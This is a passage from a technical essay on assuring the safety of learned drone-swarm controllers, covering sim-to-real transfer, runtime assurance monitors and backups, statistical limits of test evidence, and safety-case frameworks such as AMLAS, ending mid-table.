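The real drone repeated a tenth of these flights without entering an obstacle. It then flew a twelve-leg circuit among four cylinders, with a narrowest gap of 1.01 metres. It reached all twelve goals, but on one leg it went 8 centimetres into a cylinder. The cylinders were virtual, with physical objects standing in for them, so this was not necessarily a collision.

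Tan and colleagues suggest training with slightly enlarged obstacles to absorb such errors. This is sensible, but the enlargement would also have to cover the drone's body, because their collision measure in training used only the drone's centre of mass. A flight could count as collision-free while a rotor was inside the cylinder. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch an objective gap, where success in the simulator is not success in reality.

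AirGym's results and this test each involved a single drone rather than a swarm, with no downwash from neighbours, no messages between robots and no other robots reacting to its moves. The drone in the October test also received the obstacles' positions in advance and its own position from a motion-capture system.

### Adding a margin for tracking error

In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Choi, So and colleagues trained teams of drones to carry a load on cables while avoiding obstacles. Their deliberately simple simulator is two-dimensional, treats each drone as a point mass, and replaces each cable with a spring that pulls the load towards the drone. A separate controller holds the altitude.

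The team trained one policy for all the drones with DGPPO, the method that learns a barrier from the policy's own predicted violations. Each training run used three, four or five drones and a random spring stiffness. The simulator also added errors of up to 5% to positions and up to 30% to velocities.

The policy works in steps of a tenth of a second, and its commands become waypoints for a faster onboard controller. Even if every waypoint is safe, the drone may be somewhere else. The study deals with this by tightening the safety constraint. Let h be a constraint that is positive when something is unsafe, such as two drones being too close, and let o be what a drone observes. The policy must satisfy

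h(o) + L·L_O·ε ≤ 0

where ε is the largest distance the drone can ever be from its waypoint. The constants L and L_O limit how quickly h changes with the observation and how quickly the observation changes with position. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The drone is always within ε of its waypoint.
2. Its real observation therefore differs from the one at the waypoint by at most L_O·ε.
3. This difference can raise h by at most L·L_O·ε.
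4. The tightened constraint keeps h at or below −L·L_O·ε at the waypoint, so h is at most 0 at the drone's real position.

The simulated drones have a radius of 0.09 metres, so the centres of any two must stay at least 0.18 metres apart. If one drone can be up to ε metres from its waypoint, the two waypoints must be at least 0.18 + ε metres apart. If both can, they must be at least 0.18 + 2ε metres apart. The formula as written includes only a drone's own error, so it seems to need another ε for the neighbour's.

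### Does the theorem cover the real flights?

The theorem requires every drone's tracking error to stay within a limit at every moment. The paper reports mean errors, which stayed below 5.8 centimetres in all the hardware trials and were mostly between 3 and 5 centimetres. The worst error can be much larger than the mean. For example, a drone that is 3 centimetres off for 95% of a flight and 50 centimetres off for the rest has a mean error of about 5.4 centimetres.

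Even if a drone's error never exceeded 5.8 centimetres, keeping the 0.18-metre minimum would require waypoints at least 0.24 metres apart to allow for one drone's error, or 0.30 metres to allow for both. The real drones were spaced 0.20 metres apart around the load. That leaves a margin of 2 centimetres, which is less than the typical mean error of a single drone.

So the theorem does not guarantee that these flights were safe, although the team reports no collisions. The drones probably avoided collisions for two reasons. The simulated radius is generous, since Chiu and colleagues give the Crazyflie's size as 9.2 centimetres, and drones that all lag behind their waypoints in the same direction keep their spacing. A future study could make a much stronger case for safety by reporting the largest error in the distance between neighbours.

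The theorem also assumes that the policy satisfies the tightened constraint at every step. The simulations suggest that the trained policy often does not. The safety rate here is the share of drones that satisfy every constraint throughout a run. The constraints cover distances between drones, distances from drones and the load to obstacles, and how far each drone strays from its place around the load, so a violation need not be a collision. With five drones and 100 runs per condition, the results were:

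| Condition | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| Normal | 76.2% |
| 2% of messages lost | 72.4% |
| LiDAR noise of 3 cm | 71.4% |
| 5% of messages lost | 61.4% |
| LiDAR noise of 4.5 cm | 52.6% |

Even under normal conditions, more than one drone in five violated a constraint. The decline was about 5 percentage points over the first 3 centimetres of LiDAR noise and another 19 over the next 1.5 centimetres, so a test with mild noise would give a misleading idea of the effect of stronger noise. Message loss is also a practical concern, because radios in the outdoor swarm both lost and delayed messages.

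In these simulations, the barrier-based method, DGPPO, was not clearly safer than a simpler policy trained with a well-chosen fixed penalty, and the two had a similar overall balance of reward and safety. DGPPO was more accurate, bringing the load within 10 centimetres of its goal in 84% of cases, compared with 59% for the fixed-penalty policy.

On hardware, teams of three Crazyflies moved a load 2 metres in ten layouts and succeeded every time. Teams of four, five and six then each flew two layouts. The only failure was a six-drone team that stopped half a metre short of its goal, in a layout the researchers had already thinned out to make room. In another test, a team of five and a team of three carried separate loads past each other.

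These demonstrations are impressive, especially since the policy had never trained with six drones. But a central computer estimated all the positions and gave each drone's policy its local observations, so the flights probably did not test the message loss and sensor noise that degraded performance most in simulation. Apart from the test with two teams, only two of the flights used five drones, which is too few to tell whether the real safety rate is better or worse than the simulated 76%.

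### What "zero-shot transfer" establishes

Researchers call results like these zero-shot transfer, meaning that the policy runs on real robots without further training. A successful transfer shows that the simulator was good enough for that task in those conditions. It also makes gross simulator errors unlikely, such as leaving out a delay that would make the real drone oscillate.

The term still allows for manual adjustments. Choi and colleagues multiplied the payload policy's acceleration commands by 15 on the real drones, a factor they found by experiment to give stable flight. For a forest flight, Huang and colleagues held their drone near a height of half a metre and ignored everything more than 4.5 metres away, partly to keep the tree canopy from interfering. These choices are reasonable, but they are as much a part of the system as the network's weights, so a safety case has to cover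 them. Changing one means repeating at least some of the tests.

A successful transfer also doesn't show that the failure rate in the simulator holds for the real robots, because real trials are usually few and often easier than the simulated ones. Chiu and colleagues' policy, for example, had far fewer collisions on real drones than in its harder simulations, but this doesn't show that real flight is safer. The simulated failures are probably the better warning, because there were many more simulated trials in which failures could occur.

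Evidence from outdoors is especially scarce. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers from five years of four robotics and control conferences, all presenting new methods for controlling swarms, verifying them or assigning them tasks. Only 8% (about 26 papers) included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% (about three) flew more than three drones outdoors. The survey leaves out journals, so it misses some of the best recent work. Most of the other papers relied on simulation or on indoor laboratories, where motion capture and local Wi-Fi remove much of the positioning error and delay. Phillips and colleagues' own simulator delivered every message instantly, and they discovered how slow their radios were only when they flew outdoors.

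## Can an onboard monitor keep an unproved controller safe?

Neither proofs nor simulations can yet show that most swarm policies are safe on real robots. Runtime assurance lets a robot use such a policy anyway. A trusted monitor watches the robot while the policy steers it, and switches control to a trusted backup controller before the robot reaches a state from which the backup could not keep it safe. If the monitor and backup work, the robot stays safe whatever the policy commands.

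One well-known success of an onboard monitor involved a human pilot instead of a learned policy. In May 2016 a student passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9g over Arizona, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responds to the aircraft's path, so it works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted.

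### From factory software to an aircraft standard

Much of this work goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed for factories and defence systems that could not risk a faulty software update. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains why the standard safeguard of having several computers vote does not help with updates. If one computer out of three gets the new version, the other two outvote it. If two get it and it has a bug, their faulty output outvotes the third computer's.

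Simplex lets the new software run the physical system as long as the system stays within stated limits, and a trusted safety controller takes over if it doesn't. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members put bugs of their choice into its control software. According to the team, such changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a slow sorting program has been proved correct and a fast one is too complicated to verify. A system can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and run the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. There is often no quick way to tell whether a robot's command is correct, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover after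 the command. In Sha's aviation example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the 747's, can handle.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this design into requirements, mainly for drones. ASTM first approved the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. It requires four trusted components around the unproved controller. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor watches for unsafe conditions, a recovery function provides backup commands, and a switch sends either the controller's commands or the backup commands to the aircraft.

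The designer may rely on this protection only in states where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can correct it. A drone whose backup is to hover is unprotected in wind too strong for hovering, however good its monitor is. ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Designers should keep false alarms to an acceptable rate and prevent "chattering", which is frequent switching between the controller and its backup.

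### Switching in time

An onboard monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe, allowing for whatever the learned policy might do before the next check. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no backup can save.

The two drones in the earlier head-on example are 4.5 metres apart and closing at 4 m/s. Each can brake at 2 m/s², so together they need 2 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks every half second, and just after a check both policies command an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards each other. By the next check the drones are 2 metres apart and closing at 6 m/s. They now need 4.5 metres to stop, so the monitor should have switched at the previous check.

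If v is the closing speed and τ is the time between checks, the policies may keep control only if

vτ + 2τ² + (v + 4τ)²/8 ≤ 4.5

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last term is the stopping distance after it. At 4 m/s, the left side is 7 metres when checks are half a second apart and about 2.8 metres when they are a tenth of a second apart. A monitor that checks less often therefore has to interrupt the policy much earlier, often when nothing is wrong.

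Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, or the monitor can predict where the backup controller would take the robot from its current state. Prediction is usually easier for complicated vehicles. It only has to extend to a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as a hover, but it gets less accurate the further ahead it goes.

Simplex normally requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. In the paper's case study with groups of F-16s, the neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

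### Eight drones that brake when their boxes overlap

Few swarm researchers test outdoors, so the eight-drone experiment by Phillips and colleagues is especially useful. Each drone had a small Raspberry Pi computer for the monitor, a separate flight controller and a low-power radio. Every half second, each drone did the following:

1. It estimated its position and velocity, with an allowance for GPS error.
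2. It computed a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds on its current course.
3. It broadcast the box to the other drones with a time stamp.
4. It compared its own box with each box that arrived, unless the 4 seconds had already run out. If two boxes overlapped, the drone braked and hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear.

The program computes the box by pushing each face outwards as far as the drone could move in one time step. A single 4-second step gives a loose box quickly, and repeating the calculation with shorter steps takes longer but gives a tighter one. The team allowed 5 milliseconds for this, but in the first phase of flights it took up to 16 milliseconds because the program started another, longer round whenever any time was left. The team fixed this by predicting how long the next round would take.

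During the tests, the drones tracked a target on the ground, a mission designed not to set off any alarms. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same point at the same altitude, imitating a faulty command from a swarm controller. The monitors detected all 140 attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds before impact would have occurred, and the drones avoided every collision.

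A warning of 3.2 seconds is probably enough for these drones to stop. At their top speed of 10 m/s, they would travel 32 metres in that time, and they need 25 metres to stop when braking at 2 m/s². However, 3.2 seconds is an average, so some warnings came later. The number of independent tests is also uncertain. Phillips and colleagues also give 140 as the total number of individual drone flights, so one command to eight drones may count as several attempts.

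The drones flew a programmed mission rather than a learned policy. The monitor would work the same way with a learned policy, because it computes the boxes from the drone's measured motion without using the controller's code. A learned policy could, however, fail in ways that these flights did not test. Drones that converge from a distance give several seconds of warning. But in the LiDAR-guided swarm described earlier, neighbours flew about 1.5 metres apart, and a drone that swerved at 2 m/s² could hit its neighbour in about a second. A box based on the drone's current course would not include the swerve until the next update, and the neighbour would then have to wait for the message containing the new box.

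The boxes also make close formations difficult at speed. Each box covers the whole 4 seconds, so a drone flying at 10 m/s has a box more than 40 metres long. If it follows another drone 20 metres ahead, their boxes overlap and both drones brake, even if the distance between them stays constant. The test mission avoided this problem because the drones flew slowly. The monitor also protects drones only from other drones that broadcast boxes, not from trees or people.

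### When 40% of the messages are lost

On average, each drone received only about 60% of the boxes it should have. A drone can compare its box only with those that arrive, so a lost message raises no alarm.

Phillips and colleagues argue that several attempts make up for this. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one gets through 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that each loss is independent of the one before. Radio losses often come in bursts, for example when something blocks the signal or several radios transmit at once. All three patterns below have the same average loss of 40%:

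| Pattern of losses | Chance that at least one of five messages arrives |
|---|---|
| Each message is lost independently | 99% |
| After a loss, the next message is also lost 80% of the time | 84% |
| The link is dead throughout 40% of encounters and perfect in the rest | 60% |

The 99% also includes messages that arrive too late to help, since it counts a fifth message that may arrive at the moment of collision. A drone flying at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² has to start braking at least 2.5 seconds before the predicted impact. Boxes first overlap about 4 seconds before impact, which leaves 1.5 seconds for a message to arrive. With a message every half second and a typical delay of half a second, only three can arrive in time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, even if losses are independent. But in the second phase of flights, the longest delays logged by the eight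 drones ranged from 1.9 to 2.8 seconds.

The monitors still detected every attempt, probably in part because sending all eight drones to one point is an easy test for the radios. Each drone could get a warning from any of the seven others, and if losses are independent, the chance of missing all seven warnings in one round is under 0.2%. When only two drones meet, each can get a warning only from the other, so it is more likely to miss one.

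If drones treated missing messages as a sign of danger, the swarm would hardly move. Suppose a drone brakes whenever it has missed four messages in a row from any neighbour. If losses are independent, any one link is in this state about 2.6% of the time. Eight drones have 56 one-way links, so at any given moment there is a 77% chance that at least one drone has a reason to brake. With these radios, the designer has to choose between a monitor that can miss a collision and one that keeps stopping the mission.

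Larger swarms would make the radio problem worse. Using timings from the first phase, Phillips and colleagues calculate that each drone's computer could check boxes from a swarm of up to 3,968 drones in half a second. The overlap check took much longer in the second phase, and with those timings the same formula gives only about 630 drones. The network would fail long before a swarm reached either size. Eight drones together sent 16 messages a second and lost 40% of them, while 3,968 drones would send almost 8,000 a second. The team suggests giving each drone its own time slot to transmit, which would reduce interference but also limit how often each drone could send. The payload-carrying study, by comparison, simulated losses of at most 5%.

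### Backups that endanger the group

Hovering is a good backup for a drone with nothing behind it. In a formation, the drone behind also has to brake, but it starts later. At 2 m/s, a half-second delay brings it 1 metre closer. If the drones fly 1.5 metres apart and collide at 0.4 metres, that leaves a margin of only 0.1 metres. Landing can be worse, because a drone descending from the top of a formation may pass through the layers below or push the drones in them down with its downwash.

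Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so their usual backup is to fly in a circle. At 20 m/s and a 30-degree bank, the circle has a radius of about 70 metres. Two aircraft flying side by side 50 metres apart will keep that distance if they start circling in the same direction at the same moment. If one starts three seconds later, they come within about 20 metres on every lap. A backup that is safe when tested on one aircraft may therefore be unsafe in a group, so the group's safety case needs a plan that assigns each aircraft a different height or place to circle.

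One drone's alarm can also set off others, because a drone that brakes becomes an obstacle and its neighbours may have to brake in turn. After braking, the drones in the outdoor experiment hovered until the ground station released them. This is sensible for a test, but a swarm that has lost contact with the ground would hover until its batteries ran low. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of backup "latched", meaning it keeps control until a release condition is met. The alternative is to return control to the policy as soon as the robot is safe, but the policy may repeat the command that caused the alarm.

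Backups that share a trigger can fail on many drones at once. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show with 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 drones tried to make emergency landings in a river, and almost 350 were lost. Nobody was hurt. The white paper argues that redundant controllers supported by machine learning, which the institute itself develops, could have reduced the risk. That is plausible, but a simple rule about where to land might have helped as much.

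Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) note in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* that traditional Simplex covers only single robots or groups under central control. They give each robot its own monitor and backup, and prove that the whole group is safe if every robot's system keeps its own safety condition. They test the design on flocking and on ground rovers. The proof presumably does not cover a visiting robot that lacks the system.

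The ASTM standard offers little guidance on groups. It is written for a single runtime assurance system and extends to several only if their outputs are independent, meaning that they do not compete to control the same thing. Drones in a swarm formally meet this condition because each monitor commands only its own drone, but one drone's emergency stop can still cause another drone to collide.

### Checking a learned barrier in flight

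A monitor can also check the mathematical argument for a policy's safety while the robot is moving. Learned barrier functions are hard to verify because the barrier condition must hold over a huge range of states, most of which the robot will never visit. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks only the states that the robot could reach soon.

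The earlier example with four variables needed a grid of 100 million points, but a single path at the same spacing needs only about 100. The robot's exact path is uncertain, so the monitor has to check a region around the predicted one, but over a few seconds that region can still be small.

The monitor observes the robot every ε seconds. If the backup needs s seconds to make the robot safe, each check has to cover the next

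2ε + s

seconds and finish in less than ε. The first ε is the time the check itself takes, and the second is the wait for the next result. If a monitor observes ten times a second and the robot needs 2.5 seconds to stop, each check has to look 2.7 seconds ahead. As long as the checks pass, the barrier condition holds far enough ahead for the backup to act. If one fails, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger the backup.

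Henzinger and colleagues prove this, assuming that the predicted region always contains the robot's true path and that the verifier is correct. They tried the monitor on a satellite approaching another spacecraft and report that it detected violations with little computing overhead. The monitor needs no access to the policy, which is useful if a supplier keeps the network secret. False alarms are possible, because a failed check shows only that some state in the predicted region breaks the condition, and the robot may never reach that state.

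Swarms would be a much harder test. The region would have to include everything each neighbour might do, so it would grow quickly in a crowd. A learned barrier such as GCBF+ is also most likely to fail in a crowd, and many robots might then switch to their backups at once, when they have the least room to stop.

### Who checks the checker?

Critics of runtime assurance can argue that it only shifts the need for trust from the neural network to the sensors, the radios and the switching rule. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", and adding a second monitor to watch the first raises the same question.

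An onboard monitor can keep a single robot safe even when its controller is unproved. The switching rule and braking manoeuvre it relies on are far simpler than a neural network, so ordinary methods are enough to verify them. Engineers also don't have to repeat that work each time somebody retrains the policy.

An onboard monitor gives weaker assurance in a swarm, because each drone's safety depends on equipment carried by the others. In the outdoor experiment, the comparison of boxes relied on every drone's GPS position, clock and radio. If one drone's position were wrong by 5 metres, beyond the allowance of 1.5 metres, two boxes could appear separate while the drones were about to collide. A policy that used the same GPS would have the same error, so the monitor would not be an independent check. ASTM's input manager is supposed to catch bad data by checking it for consistency, but this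 is difficult on a small drone with only one source of position.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. Running a learned policy on the same small computer as the monitor could violate both conditions. A separate processor would solve that problem, but it would add weight, use more power, and not reduce radio message delays.

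The quality of the policy still matters because no real backup works every time. Suppose a backup fails once in 1,000 uses. With a good policy that triggers it once in 100 flights, the backup fails about once in 100,000 flights. With a poor policy that triggers it ten times per flight, it fails about once in 100 flights. Retraining can change how often the policy triggers the backup even if the monitor stays the same, so engineers should measure the rate of handovers to the backup again after every update.

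## How much evidence is enough, and how is it put together?

A backup controller that fails on average once in 1,000 uses will get through most test programmes without a failure. It has about a 90% chance of working every time in 100 uses. A test record with no failures therefore puts only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the strength of a safety claim depends on how low that limit is.

### What a clean record shows

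Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction p of its flights, and the result of one flight has no bearing on the next. The chance that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the upper limit is the value for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

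| Evidence | Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-guided swarm, one flight at each of five sites | 5 | 45% |
| Crazyflies with a learned barrier, swapping places | 32 | 8.9% |
| Outdoor monitors, forced collisions | 140 | 2.1% |
| Needed to show a rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.1% |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The Crazyflies may never fail at that task, but 32 trials without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 12.

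### When 140 trials are really six

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which they rarely are in swarm tests. The outdoor experiment by Phillips and colleagues included 140 individual drone flights, but the full swarm of eight flew only six times. Drones flying together share the wind, the radio traffic and the operator's commands. If each flight of the full swarm counts as one trial, six flights without a failure give an upper limit of 39%. The right upper limit for an eight-drone swarm is probably between 2.1% and 39%, a wide range for one of the best outdoor experiments in the field.

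Test flights made under the same conditions can provide less evidence than the same number spread across different conditions. Suppose a policy fails only in strong wind, which blows at the test site one day in 20. A team that makes 100 flights in one day has a 5% chance of discovering the problem. If it makes one flight on each of 100 days with independent weather, the chance is over 99%.

Adding drones to a test helps to reveal differences between radios or motors, but not a bug in the software that every drone runs.

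### The cost of a strict target

For continuous operation, engineers usually state failure rates per hour. By the same reasoning, showing that the rate is below λ requires about 3/λ hours without a failure. For an illustrative target of one failure in ten million flight hours (aviation authorities set their own levels of risk), that is about 30 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours every day, flies 2.92 million hours a year, so the test would last just over ten years.

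Even that calculation is optimistic. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 16 years. A fleet whose true failure rate exactly equals the target has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure, and one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. If failures tend to affect whole swarms, the relevant unit is the swarm-hour, and the same 1,000 drones flying as 100 swarms of ten would need over a century to accumulate 30 million swarm-hours.

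Aviation shortens such tests by counting near misses. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of how such systems are built and approved, defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Researchers estimate that fewer than one in ten of these ends in a collision. On that estimate, a fleet could meet the illustrative target by showing that it has less than one near miss per million hours. This would take 3 million hours without a near miss, which the fleet would fly in about a year.

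This shortcut doesn't transfer easily to swarms. Drones that fly 1.5 metres apart on purpose always count as a near miss under the aviation definition. A swarm needs a much smaller danger zone, and someone would have to work out how often an intrusion into that zone leads to a collision.

### What a software update does to old evidence

Ten years of flying would count in full only if the software stayed the same. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier flights tested a different controller. Even small changes can matter. After Phillips and colleagues stopped their monitor's box calculation from overrunning, the longest check for overlapping boxes rose from 12 to 710 microseconds, and the longest message delay nearly tripled. The update may have caused neither increase, but the earlier timings did not hold for the updated system.

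Evidence about propeller strength or radio range still holds after a controller gets new weights, provided that the drones fly as before. The team has to justify each piece of old evidence it wants to keep and repeat the tests for the rest. This takes a lot of work even for established systems. ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, was repeatedly tested and adjusted over 15 months, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* lists the burden of rerunning the simulations after each change as a problem.

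### Searching for failures

Simulation is cheaper than flying, but if a failure occurs once in a billion encounters, random simulation still takes billions of encounters to estimate its rate reliably. Testers who only want to find failures can search for them instead of sampling at random.

Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning program to find the most likely route to a failure. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as gusts and sensor errors. It gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. Suppose a drone would hit its neighbour after one gust of four standard deviations in otherwise calm air, or after five gusts in a row of one standard deviation each. If gusts are independent and follow a bell curve, the run of small gusts is e^(8 − 2.5), or about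 245, times as likely, but a tester who tried only extreme gusts would miss it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, and that the results contributed to its certification case. A variant looks for encounters that one system handles worse than another. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. A swarm team could use it after an update to look for situations where only the new policy fails.

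A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the opponent may have searched badly. Like domain randomization, the method also misses any hazard the simulator leaves out, such as downwash.

In swarms, testers can also look for failures where the robots' reward predictions differ. Robots trained on a shared reward should predict similar future rewards from the same situation, so if one predicts 100 and another 20, they may be about to take conflicting actions. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) run a simulated test only if the predictions differ in this way at the start. In most configurations of four benchmark environments, this exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search alone.

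The method has narrow uses so far. In these experiments, a failure meant an unusually low total reward, not necessarily a collision, and the check misses disagreements that arise later in a run. The method also needs a separate value estimate from each robot, but policies trained with PPO often share one critic, so it would not work on many of the swarm controllers described earlier.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

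Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ (probability of the run in reality ÷ probability of the run in the test)

where N is the number of runs and the sum covers only those that failed.

Suppose a severe gust occurs in one flight out of 10,000, and half of those flights end in a collision. The true collision rate is then 0.00005. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, a tester would expect one severe gust and might see no collision. If the tester puts the gust into half of the runs, about 2,500 of them end in a collision. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a collision, so the estimate is 2,500 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.00005. Ordinary simulation would need about 67 million runs to be equally precise.

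Testers rarely know in advance which conditions cause failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the cross-entropy method, which learns these conditions by running several rounds of simulations and shifting each new round towards the conditions that gave the worst results in the previous one. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) found that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling on a simulated highway with several vehicles. This gain is useful but far smaller than the one in the gust example, where the tester already knew the cause.

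The accuracy of the estimated collision rate depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. If severe gusts are ten times as common as the tester thinks, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. Importance sampling can also fail when the chosen test conditions do not cover the real ones, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes. For example, a tester who concentrates on gusts may never simulate the radio failure that causes most of the collisions.

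Researchers based the probabilities for ACAS X on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Swarms have no comparable record, so their testers will have to rely more on expert judgement. Most aviation models also describe only encounters between two aircraft, so they leave out the chain reactions that make swarms difficult.

The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters. Even if all of them had been independent and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would still have been 1.1%. The team therefore used the flights to find problems and correct the simulation tools, then used those tools to produce the statistics. This seems a good model for swarms too, since a few dozen flights can reveal an inaccurate simulator but are too few to establish a low collision rate.

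### Setting a safety margin from past errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin. Suppose a team runs 99 missions and notes the largest error in each, such as the biggest gap between a drone's predicted and actual acceleration. It takes the 90th smallest of these errors as its margin. If the next mission takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin. The team doesn't need to know how the errors are distributed.

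However, using the margin changes the robots' errors, because a wider margin keeps them farther from obstacles and so changes their paths. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) addresses this problem in simulations of 24 robots. The robots worked in four separate teams, each with three drones and three ground vehicles that kept a ring formation while passing six obstacles. A barrier filter steered each robot around the obstacles, with a margin for errors in a learned model of the forces on that robot.

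The teams ran 300 missions between them, updated the margins and repeated this ten times. Cherenson and Panagou wanted 90% confidence that at least 90% of missions would stay within the margin. This is a stronger guarantee than in the 99-mission example, so they took the 278th smallest of the 300 errors instead of the 271st, which the basic method would use. They then added about ten times the size of any change in the margins, to cover that change's effect on the robots' behaviour.

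With this allowance, more than 90% of missions stayed within the margins for both kinds of robot, even as the margins shrank from their starting values of about 1.4 m/s². Without it, that share fell below 90% and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. When each robot set its own margin and ignored changes in the others', the share for the drones also fell below 90% after the fifth round.

Cherenson and Panagou also count trials correctly. Each round produced 1,800 records from individual robots, but the method treats each mission as one data point because robots in the same mission influence one another. It assumes that missions are independent of one another and that the researchers have a valid bound on how strongly the margins affect the errors. The filter avoided only obstacles, so the study provides little evidence about collisions between robots.

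Conformal prediction also requires many trials when the target is strict. To guarantee with 95% confidence that all but one mission in a million will stay within the margin, a team would need about 3 million missions, the same number given by the formula for clean trials.

### Two guides from York and Bristol

None of these methods covers the whole problem, so a safety case has to connect them. It breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough for a proof, a test or a measurement to support it, and it records the assumptions behind each step.

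The University of York's guidance for learned components, AMLAS, is the best-known recipe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define what the learned component has to do for the system to be safe, and where.
2. Translate this into requirements for the model.
3. Specify and check the data.
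4. Train the model and record the design decisions.
5. Verify the model against the requirements.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS comes with a template for part of the argument, and the completed templates make up the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence.

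The translation in stage 2 is often the hardest part. In one AMLAS example, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. This becomes a requirement that the box the network draws around a person is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. An assessor can test that, but still has to ask whether a car whose network meets it will stop in time.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and its top claim holds only if somebody else has set the right safety requirements for the whole system. York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, calls it the first methodology with a detailed process for building a safety case for autonomous systems.

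AMLAS also focuses on networks trained from fixed datasets. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies that learn by trial and error. In the adapted version, Stage 3 produces plans for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.

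In AERoS, Abeywickrama and colleagues keep the six stages but apply them to behaviour that emerges from the whole swarm. They trace how a fault in one robot can spread through its neighbours and become a hazard for the swarm, and they write requirements for normal operation, partial failure and the worst case. One requirement for their coat-carrying robots is that high-speed collisions rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication.

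It is good to specify behaviour under faults, but nobody could test a limit of a 0.1% increase in collisions on real robots. Telling an increase that small from chance takes about five million collisions with the fault and as many without it. At one collision a day, each half of the test would last nearly 15,000 years. A requirement that allowed collisions to double, say, would be less ambitious but much easier to check.

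AERoS does not cover learning within each robot, for which its developers suggest AMLAS. A swarm with a learned policy therefore needs both.

### A small case for eight drones

Suppose eight drones use a learned policy to survey a fenced field with no people in it. The wind is light, and the software version is fixed. Each drone has a barrier filter and a separate monitor that can command it to brake. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

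| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
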